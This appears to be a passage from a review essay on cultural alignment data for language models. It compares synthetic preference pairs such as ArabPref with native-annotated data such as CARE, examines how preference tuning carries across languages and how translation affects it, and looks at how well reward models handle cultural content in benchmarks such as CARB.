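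The etiquette and travel websites include guides to 13 individual countries and a few to the Arab world in general. None is specific to the other nine countries, which include Iraq, Oman, Somalia and the Comoros. For these, Gemini presumably had to rely on CultureBank, the general guides and what it had learned in pretraining.

CARE's rejected answers are real model outputs, so they contain mistakes that models make. Gemini wrote ArabPref's discouraged behaviours as contrasts to the preferred ones, and models may rarely recommend them. Few models, for example, would advise someone to visit an Egyptian family empty-handed. A model may learn less from such a pair because it already prefers the right answer.

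### Which parts of the data did people check?

The 40 native reviewers checked ArabPref's test pairs and multiple-choice questions, but not the training pairs. Automatic filters left 15,530 English training pairs, and the final dataset contains exactly that many.

Reviewers rejected 594 of the 3,894 English candidate test pairs (15.25%), and the rejection rate varied greatly by country. This gives an idea of what the training data contain.

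| Country | Test candidates | Rejected | Share rejected | Unreviewed training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 329 | 0 | 0% | 1,219 |
| Oman | 135 | 1 | 1% | 572 |
| Tunisia | 405 | 88 | 22% | 860 |
| Algeria | 225 | 60 | 27% | 958 |
| Djibouti | 137 | 86 | 63% | 436 |
| Somalia | 144 | 112 | 78% | 488 |

If reviewers rejected each country's training pairs at the same rate as its test candidates, they would reject about 2,200 of the 15,530, including about 650 on Somalia and Djibouti. Neither country has its own website on the source list, but that can't fully explain their high rejection rates, because Oman has none either and reviewers rejected only one of its test candidates.

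Differences between reviewers may account for some of the variation. Each country had only two or three reviewers, and the Egyptian reviewers accepted every pair, which could reflect good data or lenient reviewing. Rejected pairs were not always false, because the guidelines also required reviewers to reject neutral or irrelevant behaviour.

Translating the test set into Arabic reduced it further, from the 3,300 English pairs that passed the first review to 2,964, a loss of about 10%. The Arabic training pairs had no such check.

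The table compares what people contributed to each project, starting with the least human checking of the data.

| Project | Human material | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| CultureManager | Web pages | No individual examples |
| C-Mining | Wikipedia articles | How culture-specific the topics were |
| CultureLLM | Answers to 50 survey questions | Whether 100 rewordings kept their meaning |
| CultureSynth | Mainly Wikipedia articles | Samples of questions and answers, and the public test set |
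| ArabPref | Travel guides, official advice and social media posts | Topics, test pairs and multiple-choice questions |
| CARE | Questions that native speakers selected or wrote | Every answer used for training |

### ArabPref and CARE compared

CARE has 644 Arabic questions for training, so ArabPref has about 24 times as many pairs. Liang and colleagues tuned the same models on each dataset and on both together. They also tried SFT on the formal Arabic part of PALM, a set of about 17,400 instructions and answers that native speakers curated.

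The first table shows accuracy on ArabPref's 992 multiple-choice questions in each language.

| Training | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 39.4% | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| SFT on PALM | 40.4% | 37.1% | 63.0% | 56.9% |
| DPO on CARE | 51.0% | 45.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| KTO on CARE | 50.0% | 40.1% | 66.2% | 57.8% |
| DPO on ArabPref | 52.6% | 40.2% | 67.0% | 58.0% |
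| KTO on ArabPref | 51.7% | 41.8% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DPO on both | 53.7% | 43.1% | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| KTO on both | 51.3% | 42.4% | 67.1% | 58.3% |

The most striking result is for Jais in Arabic, where DPO on CARE added 6.2 percentage points and DPO on ArabPref added 0.8. The test questions come from the same project as ArabPref and cover the same topics, so any bias in the test should favour ArabPref.

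However, the starting score for Jais is uncertain. In a separate comparison of model sizes, Liang and colleagues report 49.2% for what appears to be the same model in Arabic. If that figure is the right baseline, every form of tuning in the table lowered its score. There would then be no 6.2-point gain, though the comparison between CARE and ArabPref would still hold.

Qwen's Arabic scores after preference tuning differ by at most 1.2 points, or about 12 questions, so they don't show which dataset is better.

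The free-text results favour ArabPref. GPT-4o scored the cultural appropriateness of the models' Arabic answers from 1 to 5.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Jais |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.89 | 3.40 |
| SFT on PALM | 3.36 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| DPO on CARE | 3.24 | 4.21 | 3.36 |
| KTO on CARE | 3.17 | 4.19 | 3.37 |
| DPO on ArabPref | 3.49 | 4.01 | 4.24 |
| KTO on ArabPref | 3.50 | 4.33 | 3.62 |
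| DPO on both | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.28 |
| KTO on both | 3.37 | 4.32 | 3.86 |
| SFT on both | 3.36 | 3.94 | 4.42 |

All three models scored higher when trained with KTO on ArabPref than on CARE. Qwen's average score across cultural appropriateness, general quality and fluency was 4.38 with ArabPref and 4.07 with CARE.

For Jais, the two tests rank the datasets in opposite order. With DPO, CARE raised Jais's multiple-choice accuracy in Arabic far more than ArabPref did. But ArabPref raised its free-text score by 0.84 points, while CARE lowered it slightly. One possible reason is that GPT-4o compares free-text answers with a reference. If the references are ArabPref's own preferred behaviours, a model trained on thousands of similar sentences will tend to write something close to them.

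### Results with equal amounts of data

ArabPref's size could explain much of its success. To control for this, Liang and colleagues tuned Qwen with DPO on 30 pairs per country, or 660 in total.

| Training for Qwen, with DPO | Arabic cultural appropriateness | Arabic average | English cultural appropriateness | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.98 | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| CARE | 4.21 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
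| 660 ArabPref pairs | 3.87 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.20 |
| CARE and 660 ArabPref pairs | 4.01 | 3.96 | 4.50 | 4.40 |

At this size, the synthetic pairs did not improve cultural appropriateness in Arabic, while CARE raised it by 0.32 points. Adding the synthetic pairs to CARE lowered the Arabic scores but raised the English ones. The full ArabPref dataset eventually overtook CARE, but its best score for cultural appropriateness in Arabic was only 0.12 points higher, with about 24 times as many pairs.

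This is the closest available comparison between native judgments and synthetic pairs on Arab culture, but it involves only one model and does not isolate the effect of the human ratings, because CARE's questions and answers also differ from those in the synthetic pairs. The earlier results with MAPO suggest that CARE's human ratings explain only part of its advantage.

### Does combining the two help?

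Training on the full ArabPref and CARE together usually gave the best results. On multiple-choice questions, DPO on both datasets raised Qwen's score by 5.3 points in English and 1.1 in Arabic. Each model also got its highest average free-text score in Arabic from the combination, although the best training method was DPO for Llama, KTO for Qwen and SFT for Jais.

Jais in Arabic is again an exception. On multiple choice, CARE alone did better than both datasets together. When GPT-4o compared answers side by side, it preferred the model tuned on CARE alone in 49.6% of cases and the model tuned on both in 42.6%. But when it graded answers one at a time, it gave the model tuned on both an average of 4.34 and the model tuned on CARE alone 3.71. A gap that large should not reverse in a side-by-side comparison, so native speakers need to check the free-text scores for Jais.

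Human involvement doesn't guarantee better results. Native speakers curated PALM, but SFT on it lowered multiple-choice accuracy for both models in both languages, including a 9.2-point drop for Jais in English. The same training raised Llama's average free-text score in Arabic from 3.15 to 3.58 but lowered Qwen's from 3.98 to 3.52.

The training method may be responsible. SFT on ArabPref and CARE together cut Qwen's Arabic fluency score from 3.98 to 2.60, so SFT can damage this model whatever the data. Training on preference pairs made from PALM would have shown whether its content was at fault, but Liang and colleagues did not make such pairs.

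### Stereotypes, averages and dominant views

One of the three main objections to synthetic cultural data is that models repeat stereotypes. In a published CultureManager example, the question is how important it is to follow rules in German companies. GPT-4o labelled as "True" an answer saying that employees follow rules strictly and that rules are a "cornerstone" of workplace behaviour. Some Germans would no doubt agree, but the label doesn't account for differences between a bank and a start-up. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* relies on GPT-4o's alignment to ensure that the retrieved material is trustworthy, which gives little protection against stereotypes that GPT-4o itself repeats.

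Another objection is that synthetic data can overgeneralise. CultureLLM averages the answers from Jordan and Iraq into one "Arabic" answer to each survey question. If people in one country mostly answered 1 on a four-point scale and people in the other mostly answered 3, the model would learn 2, which few people in either country had chosen. ArabPref avoids this problem by treating each country separately, but it still shows little about how customs differ within a country.

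Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether training on CultureLLM-style data gives models distinct cultures at all. They trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of ten cultures and tested every version on offensive-language detection for every culture. If the training works as intended, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts, the Turkish version on Turkish texts, and so on. They measured this with a score for distinctiveness:

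$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cultures, and $M_{j,i}$ is the score that the version trained for culture $j$ gets on texts from culture $i$. If the Korean version scores 30 on Korean texts and the best version for those texts scores 40, Korean contributes 0.75 to the average. The average is 1 only if every version is the best for its own culture.

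Llama's score was 0.76. Versions trained for other cultures often did better than the one trained for the culture being tested, so the training taught each version little that was specific to its culture. Some of the apparent benefit also came from following instructions better, as the share of unusable replies fell from 21.2% to 10.8%. The average score on a test of general knowledge fell from 45.4 to 42.8.

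Offensive-language detection is a rough test of culture, since a model can recognise many insults without sharing anyone's values. But *CultureLLM* and *CulturePark* base most of their claims on such tests, so the result weakens those claims.

Adding more specific material to the survey data helped. When Adilazuarda and colleagues added NormAd, a collection of social norms with example situations, Llama's distinctiveness score rose from 0.76 to 0.89, while Gemma's and Qwen's rose by only 0.02 each. Adding Wikipedia articles instead raised Llama's score slightly and lowered the other two.

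The remaining objection is that generated data drift towards the views that dominate the generating model's training data. The clearest example is Abdul, who departs from Arab opinion in the CulturePark conversations. This concern is one reason CultureLLM uses GPT-4 to reword questions but not to generate answers.

A biased judge could cause the same drift when it labels preference pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) argues that a model aligned to one group's preferences is unfit to judge for people with different preferences. Its evidence is indirect. A small Llama model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers from PRISM formed separate clusters, much as they do for standard datasets, even after the researchers grouped users by location and age. This could mean that the model does not capture differences between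 groups, or that the groups mostly agreed.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that synthetic alignment data move important decisions from the people who contribute judgments to the judge model and those who write its prompts. A community that dislikes how annotators have described its customs can ask for different annotators, but it has less influence over a prompt that a company's engineers wrote for GPT-4o.

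Human data can have similar faults. CARE's two Arabic annotators could have treated their own country's customs as those of the whole Arab world. But unlike a model, an annotator has lived in at least one of the places concerned and can notice when an answer doesn't match that experience.

### Cultures for which nobody has hired annotators

Defenders of synthetic data reply that most cultures would otherwise have no data at all. ArabPref has more than 400 training pairs for each of Mauritania, Djibouti and the Comoros, and most of the world's cultures have no human ratings on that scale. Even one country's pairs would be a large share of CARE's entire Arabic section.

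Results in Bengali partly support this reply. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score for detecting racism and threats in Bengali rose from 33.0 to 41.5 with CultureLLM's data and to 50.7 with CultureManager's. In Arabic, where the untuned model already scored 65.1, CultureLLM's data lowered the score to 62.8 and CultureManager's raised it to 67.6. Synthetic data may help more where a model initially performs poorly, but two languages are too few to establish a pattern.

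But Bengali has well over 200 million speakers and a good deal of text online. For cultures with less text, the generating model has less to draw on, and developers have fewer ways to catch its mistakes. *CulturePark* acknowledges that its models mostly serve well-documented cultures, because data for training and testing others are rare. C-Mining needs enough Wikipedia articles in a language to form a group. The high rejection rates for Somalia and Djibouti show how unreliable generated pairs can be where there are no human data to replace them.

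A sensible compromise is to let models write the candidate pairs and have locals review all of them. Accepting or rejecting a pair is quicker than writing one or rating nine answers. At one pair a minute, reviewing all 15,530 of ArabPref's English training pairs would take about 260 hours. This would cost roughly $4,700 at the $18 an hour that CARE's student annotators earned. The 436 pairs about Djibouti would take just over seven hours. If reviewers rejected pairs at the same rate as in the test set, about 160 would remain, and someone from Djibouti would have to write replacements for the rest.

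## Does the data have to be in the local language?

A reviewer in Djibouti may read most easily in French, Somali, Afar or Arabic, but the pairs they review were probably first written in English. Developers have three options for cultural data. They can use English text about a culture, like the English half of ArabPref. They can translate English data, which is how the Arabic and Chinese versions of UltraFeedback were made. Or they can collect questions and answers that people wrote in the local language, like most of CARE's questions.

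The best language for the data depends on what the model should learn. Preference tuning in English improves a model's general answers in other languages, but English is poorly suited to teaching proverbs or slang. For everyday customs, English sources are sometimes better than local ones.

### How well does preference tuning carry over?

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) tested preference tuning in 23 languages when most research covered only English or Chinese. The experiments started with Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning in all 23 languages but no preference tuning.

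"RLHF Can Speak Many Languages" used about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, machine-translated into the other 22 languages Aya covers. Each prompt received two answers. Cohere's Command model, which is mainly proficient in English, wrote one in English, and it was then machine-translated. Command R+, which had multilingual training, wrote the other directly in the target language. A reward model preferred the Command R+ answer 91% of the time. The pairs therefore mostly trained Aya to avoid answers that read like translations, although some of those answers may have lost because Command was the weaker model.

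The researchers compared DPO with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the tuned model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Training pairs | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, languages not in training | RLOO, languages not in training |
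|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 50,000 in five languages | 5 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 10 | 16 | – | – |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 11 | 16 | – | – |

English pairs alone helped a little in the other 22 languages. With RLOO, spreading the same number of pairs over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese helped much more, even in the 18 languages with no training pairs. Adding those 18 languages didn't improve results further on these prompts, though it did improve summaries. With DPO, adding more languages kept helping overall, but the tuned model's lead in English fell from 18.5 points to 8 when the 50,000 pairs were split among 23 languages.

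None of this shows that cultural knowledge carries over. Prompts with cultural or geographic references were deliberately left out of the test set, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the ShareGPT prompts come disproportionately from Western users. A model that scores higher in Turkish has therefore become a better general assistant in Turkish, but it might still give poor advice about a Turkish wedding.

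### Letting the model write its own answers

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, avoided translated answers. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages, and the model being tuned wrote 64 answers to each prompt in the prompt's language. They scored the answers with a reward model that was built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, so it was clearly worse but still a plausible attempt.

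Training EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, with DPO on these pairs in all the languages together changed its average test score by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the language. The tests covered skills such as reading comprehension, grammar and general knowledge. A judge model rated the tuned model's open-ended writing above the original's in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58%.

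The researchers also asked whether translating the prompts was worthwhile. The table shows how much EuroLLM's average score in each language changed after training only in English or only in that language.

| Language tested | DPO, English | DPO, local language | SFT, English | SFT, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −5.3 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 | −1.6 | −3.9 |
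| French | +0.2 | +0.6 | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −2.9 |

With DPO, local-language data did better than English data in four of the six languages, but only the Italian difference was large. Excluding Italian, the average gain was 0.6 points with English data and 0.3 with local-language data. English data alone was therefore about as good for these general skills.

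With SFT, training on translated data gave worse results than training on English data in five of the six languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that translation errors do less harm in DPO because they affect both answers in a pair, so the better answer is still better. But only the prompts in their DPO data were translated, whereas SFT trained the model to imitate translated answers. When they ran SFT on the model's own best answers instead, the disadvantage disappeared in Danish and shrank in Dutch, French and Spanish. The translated answers were therefore probably part of the reason SFT did worse with translated data.

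All the languages in these experiments are European and use the Latin alphabet. Preferences probably transfer more easily from English to Dutch than from English to Japanese. The experiments also had no human evaluation.

### Human corrections as preference pairs

Translation can also supply human judgments. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) used texts in which people had corrected machine translations from English. It treated the corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw translation as the rejected one, with only 100 pairs in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese.

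Such pairs are noisy because the two versions often differ by a word or two. CAPO therefore changes the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The symbols are the same as in the DPO loss, but there is no reference model. The researchers set $\alpha$, which controls the weight of the added ratio, to 2.

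Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as growing when the model is confident in the preferred answer. In the formula as written, it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative. Suppose the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −60. The ratio is 0.67, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, including it lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.04. If the two values are swapped, so that the model favors the rejected answer, the ratio is 1.5 and the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.31. The ratio therefore mainly reduces the influence of pairs that contradict the model's ranking.

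That is useful when the contradiction comes from a bad label, but it could be harmful with cultural data, where a pair may contradict the model because the model hasn't learned the local custom.

GPT-4 Turbo scored models on a test of general conversation in seven languages. The model trained with CAPO averaged 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 after DPO and 7.03 before tuning. Scores also rose in French, Spanish and Japanese, which were not in the training data, but fell in German. With 80 prompts per language, some of these changes could be due to chance. The results suggest that a few hundred human corrections can improve general answers, but the test did not cover culture.

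### English, Arabic or both?

ArabPref allows a comparison on cultural material because each of its synthetic pairs exists in both English and Arabic. Liang and colleagues trained three models on the English pairs, the Arabic pairs or all of them. The table shows the average scores out of 5 that GPT-4o gave for cultural appropriateness, general quality and fluency.

| Model | Language tested | Before tuning | English pairs | Arabic pairs | Both |
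|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | English | 3.40 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.78 |
| Llama | Arabic | 3.15 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 3.59 |
| Qwen | English | 3.69 | 4.56 | 4.63 | 4.41 |
| Qwen | Arabic | 3.98 | 4.10 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| Jais | English | 3.74 | 4.34 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Jais | Arabic | 3.54 | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.31 |

Llama and Jais did best when trained on both languages, and Qwen did best when trained on one. Liang and colleagues write that English-only training was best for Qwen on both tests, but their figures show that Arabic-only training gave it a higher score in English (4.63 against 4.56).

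Using both languages may help partly because the combined set has twice as many pairs. A fairer test would use 15,530 pairs split evenly between the languages.

More surprisingly, all three models scored higher in Arabic after training on English pairs than after training on Arabic ones. The differences are small, from 0.06 to 0.14 points, but the result holds even for Jais, which its developers adapted for Arabic. Training Llama and Qwen on only Arabic pairs slightly lowered their Arabic scores.

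The ArabPref experiment compared English training pairs with Arabic translations that nobody had checked, and the English originals did slightly better. This is not evidence against data written in Arabic, because the experiment didn't include any. To test such data, researchers would need Arabic speakers to write answers to the same questions from scratch.

### What translation does to wording

Translations often keep traces of the language they came from, an effect linguists call translationese. The text may be grammatical and accurate but use words or sentence patterns that a native writer would avoid.

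*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 subtitle lines that an older translation program had rendered unnaturally, each paired with a more idiomatic version written by a native speaker. Some of the program's mistakes are obvious, such as turning "this dope watch" into "this drug watch", while others affect politeness. GPT-5 made a mistake of this kind when it translated "Why don't you go get some sleep?" word for word, which turned a caring suggestion into a question about the person's reasons in Swedish.

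The researchers then tested 16 small and medium-sized models to see which Swedish version each assigned a higher probability. Given only the Swedish, seven models assigned the human version a higher probability in more than half of the cases. None did when the prompt also included the English line. Adding earlier lines of dialogue helped, but only two models then passed 50%. The test is hard because the annotator chose lines that the program had translated badly. Still, anyone using a model to translate preference pairs has to include the English, which encouraged literal wording in this test.

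A model asked to write in the local language can still produce text that resembles a translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish original speeches in the European Parliament from human translations, which it did with over 99% accuracy in German. They then had two models write similar speeches directly in German. The classifier labelled 60.2% of the speeches by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3 70B as translations.

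The clues were often subtle. For example, German speakers use *auch* ("also") more than translators do, and the models' use of the word was closer to the translators'. But the models avoided rarer words typical of translations, such as *äußerst* ("extremely").

The rates were lower in Greek and Pashto, although the models had less training text in these languages. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the web may contain more translated text in German and Spanish, which the models imitate. Another possible cause is that models process other languages partly through English. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

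Native readers noticed less translationese than the classifier detected. In a small sample, a German reader marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated. This limits what preference data can do, because annotators can't mark down a habit they don't notice. Such a habit also matters less to users than an obvious mistake would. The more serious risk is probably a change of tone, as in the Swedish sentence about sleep, which a native speaker would notice immediately.

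### Good wording doesn't make a question local

Even a perfect translation keeps the original's cultural assumptions. Suppose an American asks how much to tip a waiter, and the preferred answer is 20%. A skilled translator could put both into natural Japanese, but diners in Japan don't usually tip. A model trained on the pair would learn to give American advice in good Japanese. Correcting the wording doesn't help, because the question itself needs to change.

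Conversely, a question can be in natural Japanese and have nothing to do with Japan, such as a request for help with code. Guo and colleagues tested this kind of data by tuning their four models on about 1,100 Chinese pairs and 200 Japanese pairs from HelpSteer3, which contains general questions with human judgments. (The earlier table comparing questions and labels therefore wrongly lists general human preferences as untested.) On average, scores on CARE's cultural questions fell by 0.25 points in Chinese and 0.04 in Japanese, whereas tuning on CARE's own pairs raised them by 0.48 and 0.22.

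HelpSteer3's Chinese pairs also did worse than the translated UltraFeedback pairs, which raised Chinese scores by 0.08. CARE and UltraFeedback both provided more pairs than HelpSteer3, so the comparisons aren't exact. But there is no sign in these results that local language and human judges improve cultural awareness when the questions aren't about culture. By contrast, most of Llama's Chinese gain came from Chinese-language pairs about other countries' customs, so the kind of question seems to matter a great deal.

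### When English sources know more

Guo and colleagues translated all of CARE into English and tested models on both versions. The models usually answered better in the local language, especially in Chinese. The advantage was clearest on literacy questions and smaller on commonsense ones.

ArabPref's multiple-choice test gave the opposite result. Three families of models all did better in English than in Arabic, and the largest Qwen3 model tested scored 73.9% in English and 71.4% in Arabic. This may be because models do better in the language the questions were written in, which was English for ArabPref and the local languages for most of CARE. The subjects also differ, as ArabPref is about behaviour and has no questions about proverbs or slang.

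The web searches by Guo and colleagues show more directly where people write down cultural knowledge. The next table gives the share of CARE's questions that native speakers could answer unaided and the average score, out of 10, of the best web page.

| Category | China: locals | China: web | Arab world: locals | Arab world: web | Japan: locals | Japan: web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 50% | 5.63 | 70% | 5.87 | 17% | 3.43 |
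| Opinion | 53% | 4.53 | 90% | 3.11 | 87% | 2.77 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.69 | 100% | 2.31 | 87% | 2.63 |
| Commonsense | 100% | 2.90 | 90% | 2.96 | 93% | 3.00 |
| Literacy | 56% | 6.53 | 20% | 7.19 | 23% | 2.97 |

For China and the Arab world, the web was least useful on the topics locals knew best. Chinese participants knew 96% of the answers about norms, but the best web pages scored only 2.69. Arab participants knew 20% of the literacy answers, and the web scored 7.19. People write down what old proverbs mean because many readers need to look them up, but few locals need to be told how to greet a neighbour.

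Searching in the local language found better pages about entities, opinions and literacy, while searching in English found better pages about norms and common sense. Guo and colleagues suggest that English did better on these because foreigners write down what locals take for granted, such as what the time on a Chinese cinema ticket means.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates this advantage, because many of the questions about norms and commonsense are based on posts about culture shock, which travellers and migrants often discuss in English.

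A model can also learn a lot about everyday life from text in the local language, even if no single page answers a question well. Guo and colleagues tested Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with extra pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese. The table shows their average scores on CARE's Japanese questions.

| Model family | Original model | Swallow version | Swallow version tuned on CARE |
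|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 2.63 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma, 9B | 5.09 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral, 7B | 2.34 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The extra Japanese training added between 1.1 and 3.1 points, far more than the preference pairs did. Averaged over the three models, commonsense scores rose by about 2 points, as much as the scores for entities and literacy. Some of the gain must come from the models writing better Japanese. But the result makes it hard to argue that English text is enough for commonsense because English web pages answer the questions more directly.

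### Which content needs which language?

Data on proverbs, slang and literature has to be entirely in the local language. An English preference pair can teach a model that the Chinese saying "never mind that three sevens are twenty-one" means "regardless of anything", but the model also has to recognise the saying in Chinese and use it when Chinese speakers would.

Collecting facts about entities mainly requires local sources. Once someone has found out where Jiafanjiu comes from, they can write the answer just as well in an English preference pair as in a Chinese one. Local-language examples are still useful for names that are easy to misread, such as the Arabic dish name that also means "flipped".

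English-language text is a good source of questions about norms and commonsense, because outsiders notice what locals leave unsaid. Locals should judge the answers, since they know nearly all of them. English preference pairs may be enough for practical matters, such as whether to carry toilet paper, but they are less suitable for customs that involve speech. An English pair can include advice to address an uncle respectfully, but it can't show the choice between *du* and *Sie*, the informal and formal German words for "you", or the verb forms that mark respect in Japanese.

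Opinions are best collected in the local language. A foreigner's blog may accurately describe how people queue, but it's weak evidence of what they think of stinky tofu. Requiring English also changes who can answer, as it did for Community Alignment's annotators in Brazil and India.

General helpfulness requires the least local data. Preference pairs in English and a few other languages improve answers in many others, so a project with little money can reserve its native speakers' time for questions about their own culture.

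## Can reward models make scarce judgments go further?

Even with well-chosen questions, native speakers can't judge every answer a model might give about their culture. A reward model trained on a few thousand of their judgments could score any number of new answers, either to guide reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several drafts. This works only if the reward model has learned something about the culture. If it has instead learned to favor answers that mention the country's name, that error will affect every score.

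Some reward models, called classifiers, output a number for each answer. Others, called generative reward models, are language models that read the answers and write a verdict, as a judge model does. A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with its log-ratio for an answer as the score.

### Why a translated test isn't enough

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages. It used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English test in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. The reward models did worse on the translations than on the English originals. Generative models lost 3% on average and the other types more than 8%, with a maximum loss of about 13%. One classifier was right 80% of the time in Spanish and 64% in Hebrew.

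The translated prompts test chat, safety and reasoning. Reviewers removed prompts with concepts specific to English, which makes the comparison between languages fairer but leaves little cultural content in the test. A reward model could therefore score highly without any information about Chinese funerals, for example.

### How CARB tests cultural awareness

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of reward models' cultural awareness. It has 8,576 sets, each with one question and four answers. The reward model must score the one right answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

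| Domain | Sets | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2,080 | Cultural Atlas, an online guide, and MANGO, a collection of statements about cultures |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms from language-learning websites and earlier datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic text |

CARB covers ten cultures, which it labels by language. The Arabic part draws on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, the Spanish part on Spain and Mexico, and the English part on the United States and Britain.

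The researchers produced each right answer by giving a strong language model the question and a reference text about the correct culture. For wrong answers, they gave three other models a reference text about a different culture. If the question was about China, that text might describe how Americans or Mexicans handle the same situation. The wrong answers were therefore fluent and would be suitable somewhere else. Software discarded wrong answers that resembled the correct reference.

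This method takes little work, but it produces only one kind of mistake. It would rarely produce an invented explanation, such as the claim that upright chopsticks insult the cook, because no culture's reference text contains it.

CARB also contains few native judgments, if any. GPT-4o translated the commonsense and values questions from English. Students then checked samples of the answers using source texts and back-translations, which suggests that they probably hadn't grown up in the culture. Agreement was 81% on whether the rejected answers were wrong, but only 72% on whether the chosen answers were appropriate.

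### Which reward models did best?

The best reward model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, chose the right answer 76.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%, and the best classifier, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. Seven of the top ten were generative. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones would probably score higher.

Every type of reward model did well on safety and worst on values. That is unsurprising, since people in the same country often disagree about values and a test with a single right answer can't reflect that disagreement.

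Qwen3 scored 83.4% in German but only 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic. The mix of questions may explain such gaps better than the amount of training data does. Values questions make up 39% of the Arabic, English and Spanish parts, where Qwen3 scored lowest, and 24% of the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the amount of training data, but this can't explain the low English score.

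### Do CARB scores predict better models?

A test of reward models is useful if it predicts how well they train other models. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They then tested the copies on *BLEnD* and on OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions.

They measured the match with r-squared, the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. R-squared was above 0.6 for CARB and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench.

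Much of this contrast comes from a single reward model. It scored 31% on M-RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%, while the other 16 all scored above 59%. Yet the copy trained with it did well on both cultural tests. Excluding that reward model raises M-RewardBench's r-squared, calculated from the published scores, from 0.02 to 0.35 on BLEnD and from 0.04 to 0.23 on OMGEval. CARB's r-squared values stay at about 0.67 and 0.65.

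In another experiment, 20 reward models each picked the best of 16 drafts. The models' ranking on CARB had an average Spearman correlation of 0.66 with their ranking by the quality of the drafts they picked, compared with 0.27 for M-RewardBench, a translated test. But the two published tables rank the quality of the same drafts differently. If the ranking in CARB's table is correct, the average for M-RewardBench is about 0.49. CARB still predicts cultural performance better than M-RewardBench, but the difference is probably smaller than the published averages suggest.

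### Does the score depend on the culture or the wording?

A reward model might pick the right answer for the wrong reason. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took commonsense questions about Arab, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, 100 for each, and changed one feature of an answer at a time. The table shows their four changes applied to the answer "In China, upright chopsticks recall a funeral."

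| What changes | Changed answer | Should the score change much? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural content | In China, upright chopsticks insult the cook. | Yes |
| Cultural label | Upright chopsticks recall a funeral. | No |
| Language | The original answer in Spanish | No |
| Wording | In China, chopsticks standing upright bring funerals to mind. | No |

The scores of the best classifier and the two best generative models in this test changed most when the cultural content changed. The scores of the other four classifiers and three generative models changed more with the label, language or wording than with the content.

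Some sensitivity to language is reasonable, because someone who asks a question in Chinese usually doesn't want the answer in Spanish. Removing the label can also leave a reader unsure which country the answer is about. A large change in score from rewording alone is harder to justify.

Reward models also react to surface features when the question isn't about culture. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared scores for the same content in standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Eight reward models scored the two versions significantly differently, and the dialect they favoured depended on the subject.

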